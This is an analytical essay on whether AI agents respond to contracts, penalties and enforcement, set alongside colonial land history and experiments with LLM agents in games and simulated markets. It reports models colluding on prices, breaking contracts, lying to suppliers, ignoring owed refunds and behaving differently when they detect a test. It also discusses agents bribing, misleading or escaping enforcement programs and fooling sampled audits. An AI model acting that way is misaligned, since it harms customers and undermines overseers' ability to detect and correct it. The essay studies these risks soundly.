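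Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, support much of the bargaining argument. The early United States had little money and no standing army, and it feared an invasion from Canada. By 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Jefferson wrote that an Indian war would cost other Americans a thousand times what a few intruders' settlements were worth. Native nations could also ally with rival European powers, much as people in Thompson's second model can threaten to move to a rival AI. France's withdrawal after 1763 weakened that threat. The British Crown then made itself the only lawful buyer of Native land, and the United States kept the rule, so Native sellers could not seek other offers.

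But Carlos and colleagues also give reasons not to equate treaties with peaceful exchange. Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented funding agreements that only the Senate approved. Land transfers continued by presidential order and statute, so the number of treaties fell partly because of a dispute within Congress.

Treaties could also be coerced or ignored. In 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost the land without payment. One of the state's senators explained that the whole US Army could not keep miners off the reservations. Carlos and colleagues cite an analysis of 595 documents, which found that the language of land agreements grew harsher through the nineteenth century.

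Most of the dispossession in their sample also began during the supposedly peaceful decades. Native nations first ceded land in 1,855 present-day counties between 1790 and 1871, and about 65 percent of those first cessions came by the end of the 1830s. The share of land ceded by then was lower, because eastern counties are smaller than western ones. Still, a weaker party can steadily lose its property even when disputes are mostly settled by negotiation. The data support the claim that a strong party restrains itself when force is expensive, but they don't show that the weaker party keeps its property.

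### Who pays for a raid

The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada, traded with the Mi'kmaq people there for more than a century with hardly any state. In *Trade or raid*, Candela and Geloso (2020) report almost no violence between the two groups until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755. They also estimate that the Acadians were richer than the French settlers in Quebec and about as well off as New Englanders.

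Their explanation is that anyone who wanted to raid would have had to bear the burden themselves. Acadia had hardly any officials and no army, and both peoples made collective decisions by broad agreement, so a few people who wanted land could not drag everyone else into a war. Settlers elsewhere could often get others to fight for them. In 1665, when Quebec had 3,215 colonists, France sent a regiment of 1,200 soldiers, paid for by the French empire as a whole, who fought the Mohawks.

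People aren't necessarily safer without a state. Candela and Geloso note that Canada saw less conflict than the United States between 1776 and 1867, when officials in London managed relations with Native peoples. Britain paid for the troops and needed Native allies. In both Acadia and British Canada, whoever could start a war also bore the burden of it. That may be hard to arrange with AIs, because a few of them could start a war and leave the rest to face the retaliation.

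### Jefferson, Jackson and the Cherokee

Assadi uses American history to argue that total expropriation rarely makes sense, even for the strong. He says Jefferson wanted tribes to switch from hunting to modern farming, so that they would need much less land and could part with the rest without harm. Assadi, who told Filan he was no expert on the period, called this a "semi-coerced sale". He argues that the policy was working with the Cherokee until Andrew Jackson's government abandoned it, out of racism and because it lacked the police to keep white settlers out. He thinks abandoning it was a mistake even on selfish grounds, since other tribes learned not to trust the United States and fought harder.

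Carlos and colleagues describe the Cherokee as productive farmers and cite research showing that they grew more than they needed. Federal law had allowed the army to remove squatters since 1807, but the government rarely used this power. Jackson supported removing the Cherokee.

Jefferson and Jackson differed less than this contrast suggests. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then agree to give up land. He expected the tribes eventually to become American citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. The Supreme Court had begun to weaken Native land titles by 1810, long before Jackson took office. As squatters gained votes, Congress moved from forbidding their settlements to giving them the first right to buy the land. By 1830, when Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, Jackson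 was leading a movement with broad support.

The Cherokee tried to use American law. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory, but this didn't stop their removal. Three years later, a group of Cherokee willing to leave signed a treaty giving up the land. The Cherokee Nation called the treaty invalid, and Carlos and colleagues agree that it was invalid under both Cherokee and US law. The federal government said it could not protect the Cherokee, and its army marched them to what is now Oklahoma. In a count of treaties and battles, this forced removal would appear as a treaty.

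Removal could have been a bad bargain for the United States but a rational one for those who pushed for it, because settlers gained farmland and a goldfield while taxpayers across the country paid for the army. Assadi is probably right that broken promises made later negotiations harder, but later land agreements moved further in the government's favour. Nobody has shown that the extra cost of the wars exceeded what the government saved by paying less for land.

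The removal also seems to weaken the claim that owners spare others for fear of being next. Carlos and colleagues argue that settlers' property rights grew stronger as Native rights weakened. In 1840, soon after the army marched the Cherokee west, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described Americans as keener about property than any other people. White landowners evidently did not see the loss of Cherokee farms as a threat to their own.

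### What conquerors left in place

Assadi cites Tasmania as a case where total expropriation did serve the conquerors' interests. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. He says its isolated people lost many of their tools and skills, and had no authorities for Europeans to negotiate with when they arrived around 1800. Colonists killed many of them in a short war, and the colony moved the survivors to a penal settlement, where they gradually died out. Assadi thinks such an extreme outcome required an enormous gap in technology and no shared legal system.

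Negotiation was possible, though. From 1830, a government agent named George Augustus Robinson travelled among the surviving bands and persuaded most of them to move to Flinders Island. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that they made peace on terms the government then ignored. Nobody could force the government to keep its word. Thousands of people today trace their descent to the Tasmanians.

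The colony's economy also helps to explain what happened. Settlers wanted the grasslands for sheep, and convicts supplied much of the labour. The Tasmanians had little that the colonists wanted apart from the land. People would be in the same position once their land was worth more to the ruler without them.

In other cases, conquerors needed the people they had conquered. In an often-told story that Assadi repeats, the Mongols considered killing the farmers of conquered China and turning their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead. This is a simple case of Olson's argument, and the outcome depended on the farmers' taxes being worth more than the pasture. Assadi also notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because that made Mexico easier to govern. Ordinary Mexicans, who were less useful as intermediaries, owed the conquerors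 labour and tribute.

His other example is India, where the British never confiscated all property, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after the British had left. Many princes did survive, but in the decade before the rebellion of 1857, the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, annexed several princes' states. Queen Victoria promised to respect the remaining princes' rights only in 1858, after the rebellion had shown how dangerous further annexations might be. Hyderabad, the best-known of the surviving states, kept its ruler but handed the Company control of a rich cotton district in 1853.

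Millions of Indians had no throne to bargain with and depended on their ruler's interest in taxes, which did not protect them well. The East India Company kept collecting land tax in Bengal during the famine of 1769–70, when millions died. Its encompassing interest gave it a reason to keep Bengal productive over the long run, but its officials and shareholders wanted revenue that year. A powerful AI firm might have the same conflict between its long-term interests and those of the people or systems running it.

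### Gradual mixing and sudden encounters

These cases offer a test of Assadi's prediction that a sudden encounter with AIs would be more dangerous for humans than gradual mixing.

| Case | How the sides met | What the newcomers wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acadians and Mi'kmaq | Gradually, through trade | Farmland and trade | Over a century of peace |
| Cherokee | Gradually, through decades of treaties | Farmland and gold | They lost their homeland |
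| Native communities in Michigan | Gradually, through treaties | Land, though less eagerly | Most stayed |
| British India | Gradually, through trade before conquest | Taxes and trade | Heavy taxes, but many rulers survived |
| Spanish Mexico | Suddenly | Labour and tribute | Nobles kept rank, others owed labour |
| Tasmania | Suddenly | Grazing land | The survivors lost the island |

The pattern fits the newcomers' aims better than the speed of their arrival. Spain met the Aztecs suddenly but kept them on the land because it needed workers. The Cherokee had decades to adapt and adopted much of the settlers' way of life, but the settlers preferred to have Cherokee land empty.

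In Michigan, officials encouraged Native communities to move west, but only 651 of some 8,000 people went. Some who stayed bought land at public sales with money from earlier treaties. Carlos and colleagues think the communities could stay probably because Michigan's climate and land attracted fewer settlers than Georgia's. The result is mixed for Assadi, because ordinary title may have helped them stay but was tested less severely than in Georgia.

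He could reply that the Cherokee never shared a property system with the settlers, because they remained a separate nation. His proposal would have AIs and humans hold shares in the same companies and sue in the same courts. The United States later tried something closer to this when, from 1887, it divided many reservations into individual plots under American property law and sold much of the remaining land to settlers. Many Native owners then lost their plots through sales, unpaid taxes or fraud. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, mostly through transfers that American law allowed.

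## How present AI agents behave under rules, contracts and sanctions

The settlers, the Cherokee and the Mi'kmaq all knew what a threat, a price or a treaty was. To test whether AI agents respond to such things, researchers can put them in a game with fixed payoffs and add or remove a rule, a contract or a penalty. Nearly all recent tests use language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which are programs trained on large amounts of text.

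### Cooperation when nothing enforces it

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the small Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. When the models played once with no further rules, five of the six almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and seldom in the fourth.

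Some older models had looked much more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every agent got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. If all seven put in everything, each would get 32 tokens. But an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it puts in, so it does better by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do.

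In every round the agents also chose between two groups, only one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The table gives the results for some of the models alongside those for people in a 2006 experiment with a similar design by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average payment, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
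| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last three, which contributed the least, are OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning can make a model less cooperative, but their evidence for some models is limited, since they ran o1-preview only once. Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning is not the whole explanation, because their models defected whether or not they reasoned. The two studies' results more likely differ because the 2025 experiment gave the agents no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise points. If so, the older models were generous only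 by default, and a one-line instruction, which anyone deploying an agent to make money will probably include, could remove that generosity.

### Agents as enforcers

The traders whom Greif described punished cheats themselves, without a court. Punishing free-riders in the public-goods game would have taken few tokens. An agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens in a group of seven gains about 15 compared with one that contributes them all. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target, so if the other six members spent one token each, the free-rider would lose 18. But every member would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

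People punished more often than they rewarded, and almost all of them ended up in the group that allowed punishment. The models mostly rewarded each other. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged, because one member gains the token that another spends, whereas each token spent on punishment reduces the total by 4. But rewards do little to change the behavior of an agent that is content to keep its own 20 tokens.

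This experiment doesn't clearly show whether sanctions changed how much the models contributed, because the agents chose their own group and cooperative models may have been more likely to choose the one with sanctions. The o3-mini agents with medium reasoning chose that group every time but still contributed only about half their tokens.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* provides better causal evidence because it compares the same game with and without a punishment stage. The 2026 paper reports that punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered language-model agents' contributions, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, at every scale tested. The agents contributed less because sanctioning cost them something, not because of the word used for the sanction. People who were punished often retaliated in the next round, while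 the agents' punishments were almost unrelated to those they had just received.

The absence of retaliation here suggests that the agents did not connect what others did to them in one round with what they should do in the next. Deterrence depends on that connection, so groups of current AI agents seem unlikely to police themselves as merchants did, at least without a good deal of help from whoever designs the market.

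### Contracts that carry themselves out

Results are much better when the rules of the game enforce the bargain. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents sign binding agreements to transfer reward to one another under stated conditions. The agents learned by trial and error from rewards and had no skill with language. The researchers proved that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and can see everything that happens, every stable outcome between selfish players is also the best one for the group. In their experiments, agents trained with a method designed for such contracts reached high total payoffs.

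Tewolde and colleagues tried a similar idea on language models. Each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winning proposal took effect if they accepted it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a contract could make any player who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 2. A lone defector would end up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

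They compared contracts with three other arrangements. In one, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. In another, players met new partners each round and could see their records. In the third, players could hand their move to a mediator, a program whose plan everyone knew in advance. For example, it might cooperate if both players had handed over their moves, and defect otherwise. The scores in the table are averages over all four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

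| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partner's record, and the records of its past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation's weak results matter for whether agents could trade without courts. Although all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation in theory, the agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, contrary to the theory. Repeated play with the same partner worked much better, but most trade between strangers is not repeated in this way.

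The last column bears on Hendrycks's argument about natural selection. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal numbers of each model, then increased the shares of models with higher payoffs over 1,000 steps. The more cooperative models died out when there was no arrangement, but the defectors died out with contracts, mediators or repeated play. Selection can therefore favour cooperative agents if the rules give them higher payoffs. However, the simulation changed only the shares of six fixed models, so it could not produce a new agent that had learned to cheat the contract.

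Even where contracts worked, the gains were uneven. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Claude was sometimes too generous to partners that exploited it. If these agents had been trading for people, some of those people would have lost out because their agent bargained poorly, even though every contract held.

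In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents decided for themselves what to promise. Two copies of the same model crossed a small board of red and blue squares. Each had plenty of chips of one colour but needed the other colour for some squares. A player scored 20 for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. In one version, players could promise to spend chips on each other's later moves, but could break those promises.

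Suppose the stronger player can reach its goal alone and finish with 70 points, while the weaker is stuck at 0 because it lacks the chip for one square. If the stronger player paid for that square, it would drop to 65 and the weaker would rise to 75. The stronger player has no reason within the game to do this. But if the weaker player can make a binding promise to hand over 20 points at the end, the stronger finishes with 85 and the weaker with 55. In some versions of the experiment, a program enforced such terms automatically. In another, a separate language model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

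Across six models, Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Without contracts, the agents did poorly when one side was stronger, a situation humans might one day face. But players in this game could not use their strength to escape contracts they had signed. Qwen-3-235B, one of the six models tested, also enforced the contracts. It judged accurately here, but having a model judge models like itself would raise questions about its impartiality if more were at stake.

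### Promises that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a game where nothing compelled them to keep their agreements. Agents playing a caterer and a customer negotiated a contract in ordinary English, then carried it out over several weeks of payments and deliveries. Prices changed at random, food spoiled and some deliveries went missing.

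The agents made good contracts when conditions were predictable. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings reached a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple rule of thumb did better. Unless told to include them, the agents also left out clauses covering what would happen if something went wrong.

In 16 to 90 percent of games, agents with a contract cheated for extra profit while their partners were keeping to it. Making the contract easier to fulfil did not reduce the cheating, so bad luck was not the main cause. Telling agents not to cheat, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

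This is the clearest evidence that present agents respond to a change in the rules. However, the agents that kept their promises earned significantly less. Cheating benefits the agent's principal at the other party's expense, so a principal who cares only about profit has a reason to leave the instruction out. O'Keefe and colleagues propose building obedience to the law into agents, partly to take that choice away from the principal.

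In this game, only the supplier knew how likely food was to spoil or go missing, so it could in principle pass off a short delivery as an accident. The breach rates do not separate this disguised cheating from open cheating. The distinction matters because registries, bonds and fines all depend on someone noticing the breach.

### When the cooperators are sellers

In all of these games, the players' own payoffs were the only measure of success. If the players are sellers, their cooperation may come at the expense of buyers, who are not players. This can happen in a market where two firms make the same two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total number of units of it that the two firms sell. This is a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities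 and those quantities determine the price.

| Per round | Firms compete | Each firm sells only its better product |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63 | 70 |
| Units sold of each product | 73 | 60 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' gain, over both products | 2,689 | 1,800 |

Splitting the market earns the two firms an extra 711 between them and costs buyers 889. A firm that broke the arrangement by selling 20 units of the other's product would earn 2,000 in that round, while the other's profit would fall to 1,200, so the firms also face a prisoner's dilemma. If a breach ended the arrangement for good, each firm would do better to keep to it whenever it valued the next round at least 36 percent as much as the current one. The buyer and seller in the first section had to value the next round at least 50 percent as much, so this cartel is easier to sustain than their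 honest trade. A self-executing contract would sustain the cartel even if the firms cared nothing about future rounds, which is a reason to want courts that can refuse to enforce a bargain.

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), two learning agents that could make binding contracts with each other eliminated a third that could not, and shared the win. If two players offered identical contracts, the game forced both to keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of AIs that can verify one another's promises when humans cannot. This outcome is much more likely in a game where one side's gain is always another's loss than in an ordinary economy.

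In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, without a contract or instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

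That makes the problem harder than the one Hadfield and Koh described in earlier pricing software. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the older programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. Language models avoid both obstacles to collusion. If earlier programs colluded because they had never tried undercutting a rival, a regulator could make them try it. But an agent that holds its price because it expects retaliation already understands undercutting, and more exploration might only confirm that expectation. Banning suspicious instructions would not help much either if innocent phrases have the same effect.

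### A written ban and a ban with fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop collusion in a market like the one in the table. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes two copies of one model and sometimes two different ones. There were 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rule. In the second, their instructions forbade collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program monitored the public sales figures, issued warnings, then fined a firm 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and could suspend it. Firms could also earn their way back to good standing.

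| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. Grok firms colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more, with an average score of 3.60 instead of 2.93. Fines reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The difference between the ban and the fines is the strongest result so far for institutions with real penalties, because the researchers changed only the rules.

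This seems to conflict with the finding of Sajja and colleagues that instructions could help cut cheating sharply. But the two rules cover different kinds of conduct. An agent can easily tell whether it is delivering the meals it promised, whereas two firms can drift into selling separate products over many rounds without either taking a step that looks like a breach. Instructions may therefore work best for duties that an agent can check against its own actions, and outside monitoring may matter more when the harm comes from several agents' combined actions.

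The fines worked mainly by punishing firms caught in the act. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, with the first penalty coming around the fifth round. To deter any breach, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain. In the market above, a perfect split brings each firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35 percent of a firm's 1,800 profit would deter it only if the chance of a fine were at least 56 percent. At the top rate of 100 percent, a 20 percent chance would be enough. The escalating scale therefore did much to make up for imperfect detection.

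The experiment has two serious weaknesses. The program detected collusion by how concentrated sales were and how far each firm specialised, and the researchers scored collusion by the same measures, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would have counted as reformed. Sales were also public, so no firm could collude in secret.

Dividing the market does not necessarily mean overcharging buyers. The experiment repeats the design of *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which firms run by earlier GPT models split two products between them without instructions to collude. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, those firms often settled at about 80 of one product and 5 of the other. If those figures are units sold, the price in the market above would be 57.50, lower than under competition, and each firm would earn about what it would have earned by competing.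 Buyers would have lost nothing in that round, but they would have depended on a single firm for almost all of each product. The fall in profits under fines doesn't clearly show that buyers benefited either, because part of it was the fines themselves. Comparing the prices buyers paid would be a better test of harm.

### Vending machines with a manager who does nothing

The company Andon Labs runs a longer and messier test. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model manages a vending machine for a year in simulation. It handles stock, prices, daily fees and suppliers who may try to cheat it. In the competitive version, Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

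Models have repeatedly formed cartels on Vending-Bench. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised one. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported a reversal. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate, and it lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer.

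In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten, so the difference is at best weak evidence that Fable 5 colludes more readily. Andon Labs' explanation is that Fable 5 interacted much more with the other agents. A model that rarely writes to its rivals has fewer chances to fix prices with them.

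In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a vending simulation under human pseudonyms, so each knew its rivals were AIs but not which ones. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices after learning they would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It finished first, with about $7,400, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises press reports. Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200.

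TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a test in which agents were instructed simply to make more money than the other models. Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rivals and ignored customers who were owed refunds. The agents could report misconduct to a manager, but every complaint received the same automatic reply that management might or might not act.

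Breaking a cartel agreement can be good for buyers, since undercutting an illegal price floor is what competition law is meant to encourage. The unpaid refunds are a clearer sign of trouble because customers lost money. The test had no comparison with a manager who investigates complaints and takes money from offenders, so the results show how these models behave when enforcement is a sham, but not how much of the misconduct such a manager would prevent.

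Agents sometimes enforce their own cartels. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post and therefore weak evidence, describes auctions of eight rounds with three buyers and three sellers, all run by language models. Every model tested used a message channel to agree on price floors, and the agents then enforced them on one another. This result fits poorly with the finding that agents seldom punish free-riders. One difference is that the auction agents could talk to one another, whereas those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could not. A group may find it easier to punish an offender when its members can name the offender and the rule.

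### Markets where agents act for people

Buyers might protect themselves better if they had agents too. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, to study this. Agents for customers search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, while other agents act for the businesses. Because the customers and firms are invented, researchers can calculate how much better off perfect agents would have made them. They can also see whether a business gains by manipulating the customers' agents. This is closer to what matters in law than the vending machine contest, because it counts buyers' gains as well as sellers'.

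Anthropic's *Project Deal* ran a classified-ads marketplace for its San Francisco staff for one week, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. The company wanted to know whether the agents could work out what people wanted, and whether stronger models would get better deals than weaker ones. Earlier, Anthropic had let Claude run a small vending business in its office to see whether results from simulations carried over to a real shop.

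An office marketplace has real goods and real customers, which removes one weakness of the simulations. But the office provides its own enforcement, because colleagues who feel cheated can complain to the employer that runs the market. Sellers also have little to gain from a cartel that lasts a week. Such a market is therefore a good test of whether an agent serves its principal, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would treat a stranger who could not find it again.

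### What stronger agents would change

The agents in these tests had whatever goals their instructions gave them, and only for the length of the game. Good results from instructions may therefore not carry over to agents with lasting goals of their own. Asking such an agent to keep its promises might have little effect, or might only teach it which breaches to hide. Results from penalties should carry over better, because a fine works on any agent that wants what the fine takes away. Agents that could plan further ahead might even respond to penalties more sensibly than present ones, which seem to make little use of what happened to them in the previous round.

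The fines in these experiments took points or simulated money, which mattered to the agents only because of their instructions. No agent kept anything after the game ended. The experiments therefore don't test the central claim of Salib and Goldstein, and of Assadi, that property would give an AI a reason to behave. Testing it would require agents that keep their earnings from one task to the next and can use them for something they want.

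More capable agents may also behave well because they recognise a test. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which models acted differently when they inferred that someone was evaluating them, and give this as one reason for preferring rules based on public evidence. Bad behaviour in tests may not carry over to real markets either, since a model that fixes prices in an obvious simulation may be playing the game as it thinks the designers intended.

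The largest gap in the evidence is that, in each test with binding contracts or automatic fines, the points were moved by a program that the agents could not reach. No firm could bribe the program, mislead it about sales, switch it off or escape it by copying itself to another market. Thompson, Assadi, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about agents that can do such things, so these tests cannot settle their disagreement.

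A successful penalty also creates a reason to attack whoever imposes it. In the two-product market, fines that stopped the firms from dividing the market between them would cost each firm 356 a round. If each round counted 95 percent as much as the one before, escaping the fines for good would be worth about 7,100 to each firm, or nearly five rounds of competitive profit. An experiment could let the agents pay to escape the fines, vary the price and the chance of getting caught, and record when they chose to do so instead of paying the fines.

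## Who holds the power to enforce

The fines in those experiments came from a program that no agent could access. Outside the laboratory, inspectors, judges, police officers and legislators do this job, and AI is starting to take over parts of it. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, describes AI agents that are first subject to the law, then use it by signing contracts and going to court, and finally write and enforce it, including the rules that apply to them. Whether enforcement has to stay under human control, and whether it can, depends on the part of enforcement in question.

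### The four parts of enforcement

A breach leads to a sanction only if somebody detects it, somebody judges it and somebody imposes the penalty. Whoever has the power to change the rules can also prevent the sanction by making the breach legal.

| Part | Who does it now | What AI is likely to take over first | What a human needs to check or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Inspectors, auditors, police, victims, and companies watching their own systems | Searching records for fraud or tax evasion | The original records, and test cases the AI can't recognise |
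| Judging | Judges, juries, regulators | Legal research and draft opinions, then small routine claims | Reasons a person can follow, and an appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the same AI |
| Sanctioning | Courts order it, and police, banks and officials carry it out | Automatic fines and account freezes | The means to stop the system and return what it took |
| Changing the rules | Legislatures and regulators | Drafting bills and regulations | Time to read the draft, independent advice and the power to repeal it |

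AI has advanced furthest in legal research and drafting. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city government used it to draft legislation in 2023, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to do the same nationally. Some American federal judges have used it to research case law and draft opinions. In all these cases a person can still overrule the software, but has to know when to.

Suppose an AI screens a million transactions a month for a regulator, and officials recheck some of them at random. If the AI wrongly clears 1 percent, rechecking 300 gives the officials a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. But if it wrongly clears only ten, all for one favoured firm, they would have to recheck about 259,000 to have the same chance. Small random samples can therefore show that an AI is competent on average, but not that it is loyal in the few cases where somebody has a lot to gain. Officials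 could also plant fake breaches, but this works only if the AI does not recognise them as tests.

A second AI could check the first, but only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses one breach in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but could miss as many as one in ten if they shared blind spots. Kolt thinks shared blind spots are likely, because developers will probably build most legal agents on a few leading models.

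Someone may have the legal authority to impose or reverse a sanction but lack the practical ability. Kolt lists the obvious penalties for an AI, such as disabling it, taking its assets or deleting it. He doubts that developers will want to build in penalties that could lose them business, that people could always disable an agent more capable than they are, and that such threats would deter an AI whose motives differ from ours. Undoing a sanction that an AI has imposed can be just as hard. If software freezes a firm's accounts and the firm goes bankrupt before the hearing, winning the appeal won't restore the firm. An agency that has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand can't switch the software off without stopping enforcement altogether.

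An AI that helps write the rules might favour itself. Kolt imagines one that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations so that AIs can trade more freely. He also points out that Anthropic lists several Claude models, alongside five employees, as authors of the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. The company invited the models into that role, without any scheming on their part.

Better detection can make a law harsher in practice without anyone voting on it. If the fine for a minor offence is 100 and the police catch one offender in twenty, offenders pay 5 per offence on average. If cameras and AI catch everybody, they pay 100. Kolt worries that such "perfect enforcement" would end civil disobedience, and that people who want to challenge a law might face penalties before a court hears them. Perfect enforcement may also be unnecessary, since catching one rule-breaker in twenty was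 enough in the earlier market example.

Kolt also asks who would direct the enforcing AIs. A company could tell them to overlook breaches that helped its business, and an authoritarian government could turn them on dissidents. Controlling one stage of enforcement is enough to protect a favored party. If the authorities detect half of all breaches, convict in 80 percent of those cases and collect the penalty in 90 percent of convictions, 36 percent of breaches lead to a sanction. A firm that could hide nine in ten of the breaches they would have detected would cut its own figure to 3.6 percent, even if the conviction and collection rates stayed the same.

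### Why a ruler's promise is hard to believe

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied an older version of this problem. They asked how a state that could seize its subjects' property could convince them that it wouldn't. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. A year later he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628.

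A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, just as the merchants' agents had a reason to be honest. North and Weingast accept this but argue that it fails when the ruler's survival is in doubt, as it often was in wartime. Suppose repaying would cost a king 110 today, and a reputation for repaying is worth 10 a year to him forever, starting next year. If each year counts 95 percent as much as the one before, his reputation is worth 190 and he repays. If a war gives him only an even chance of keeping his throne this year, it is worth 95 and he keeps the money. Similarly, the patient AI ruler that Thompson describes might take everything if it feared, even for one year, that a rival was about to overthrow it.

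North and Weingast credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, with solving this problem in England. After that, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit its spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The English had dethroned two kings in forty years, so the threat to remove another was believable. In return, Parliament gave William enough money to fight France. No third party could enforce the bargain, so it lasted only because both sides gained by keeping it.

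These restraints supplement reputation. The king in the example gains 15 by defaulting in his dangerous year, so any restraint that added a penalty of more than 15 would have deterred him.

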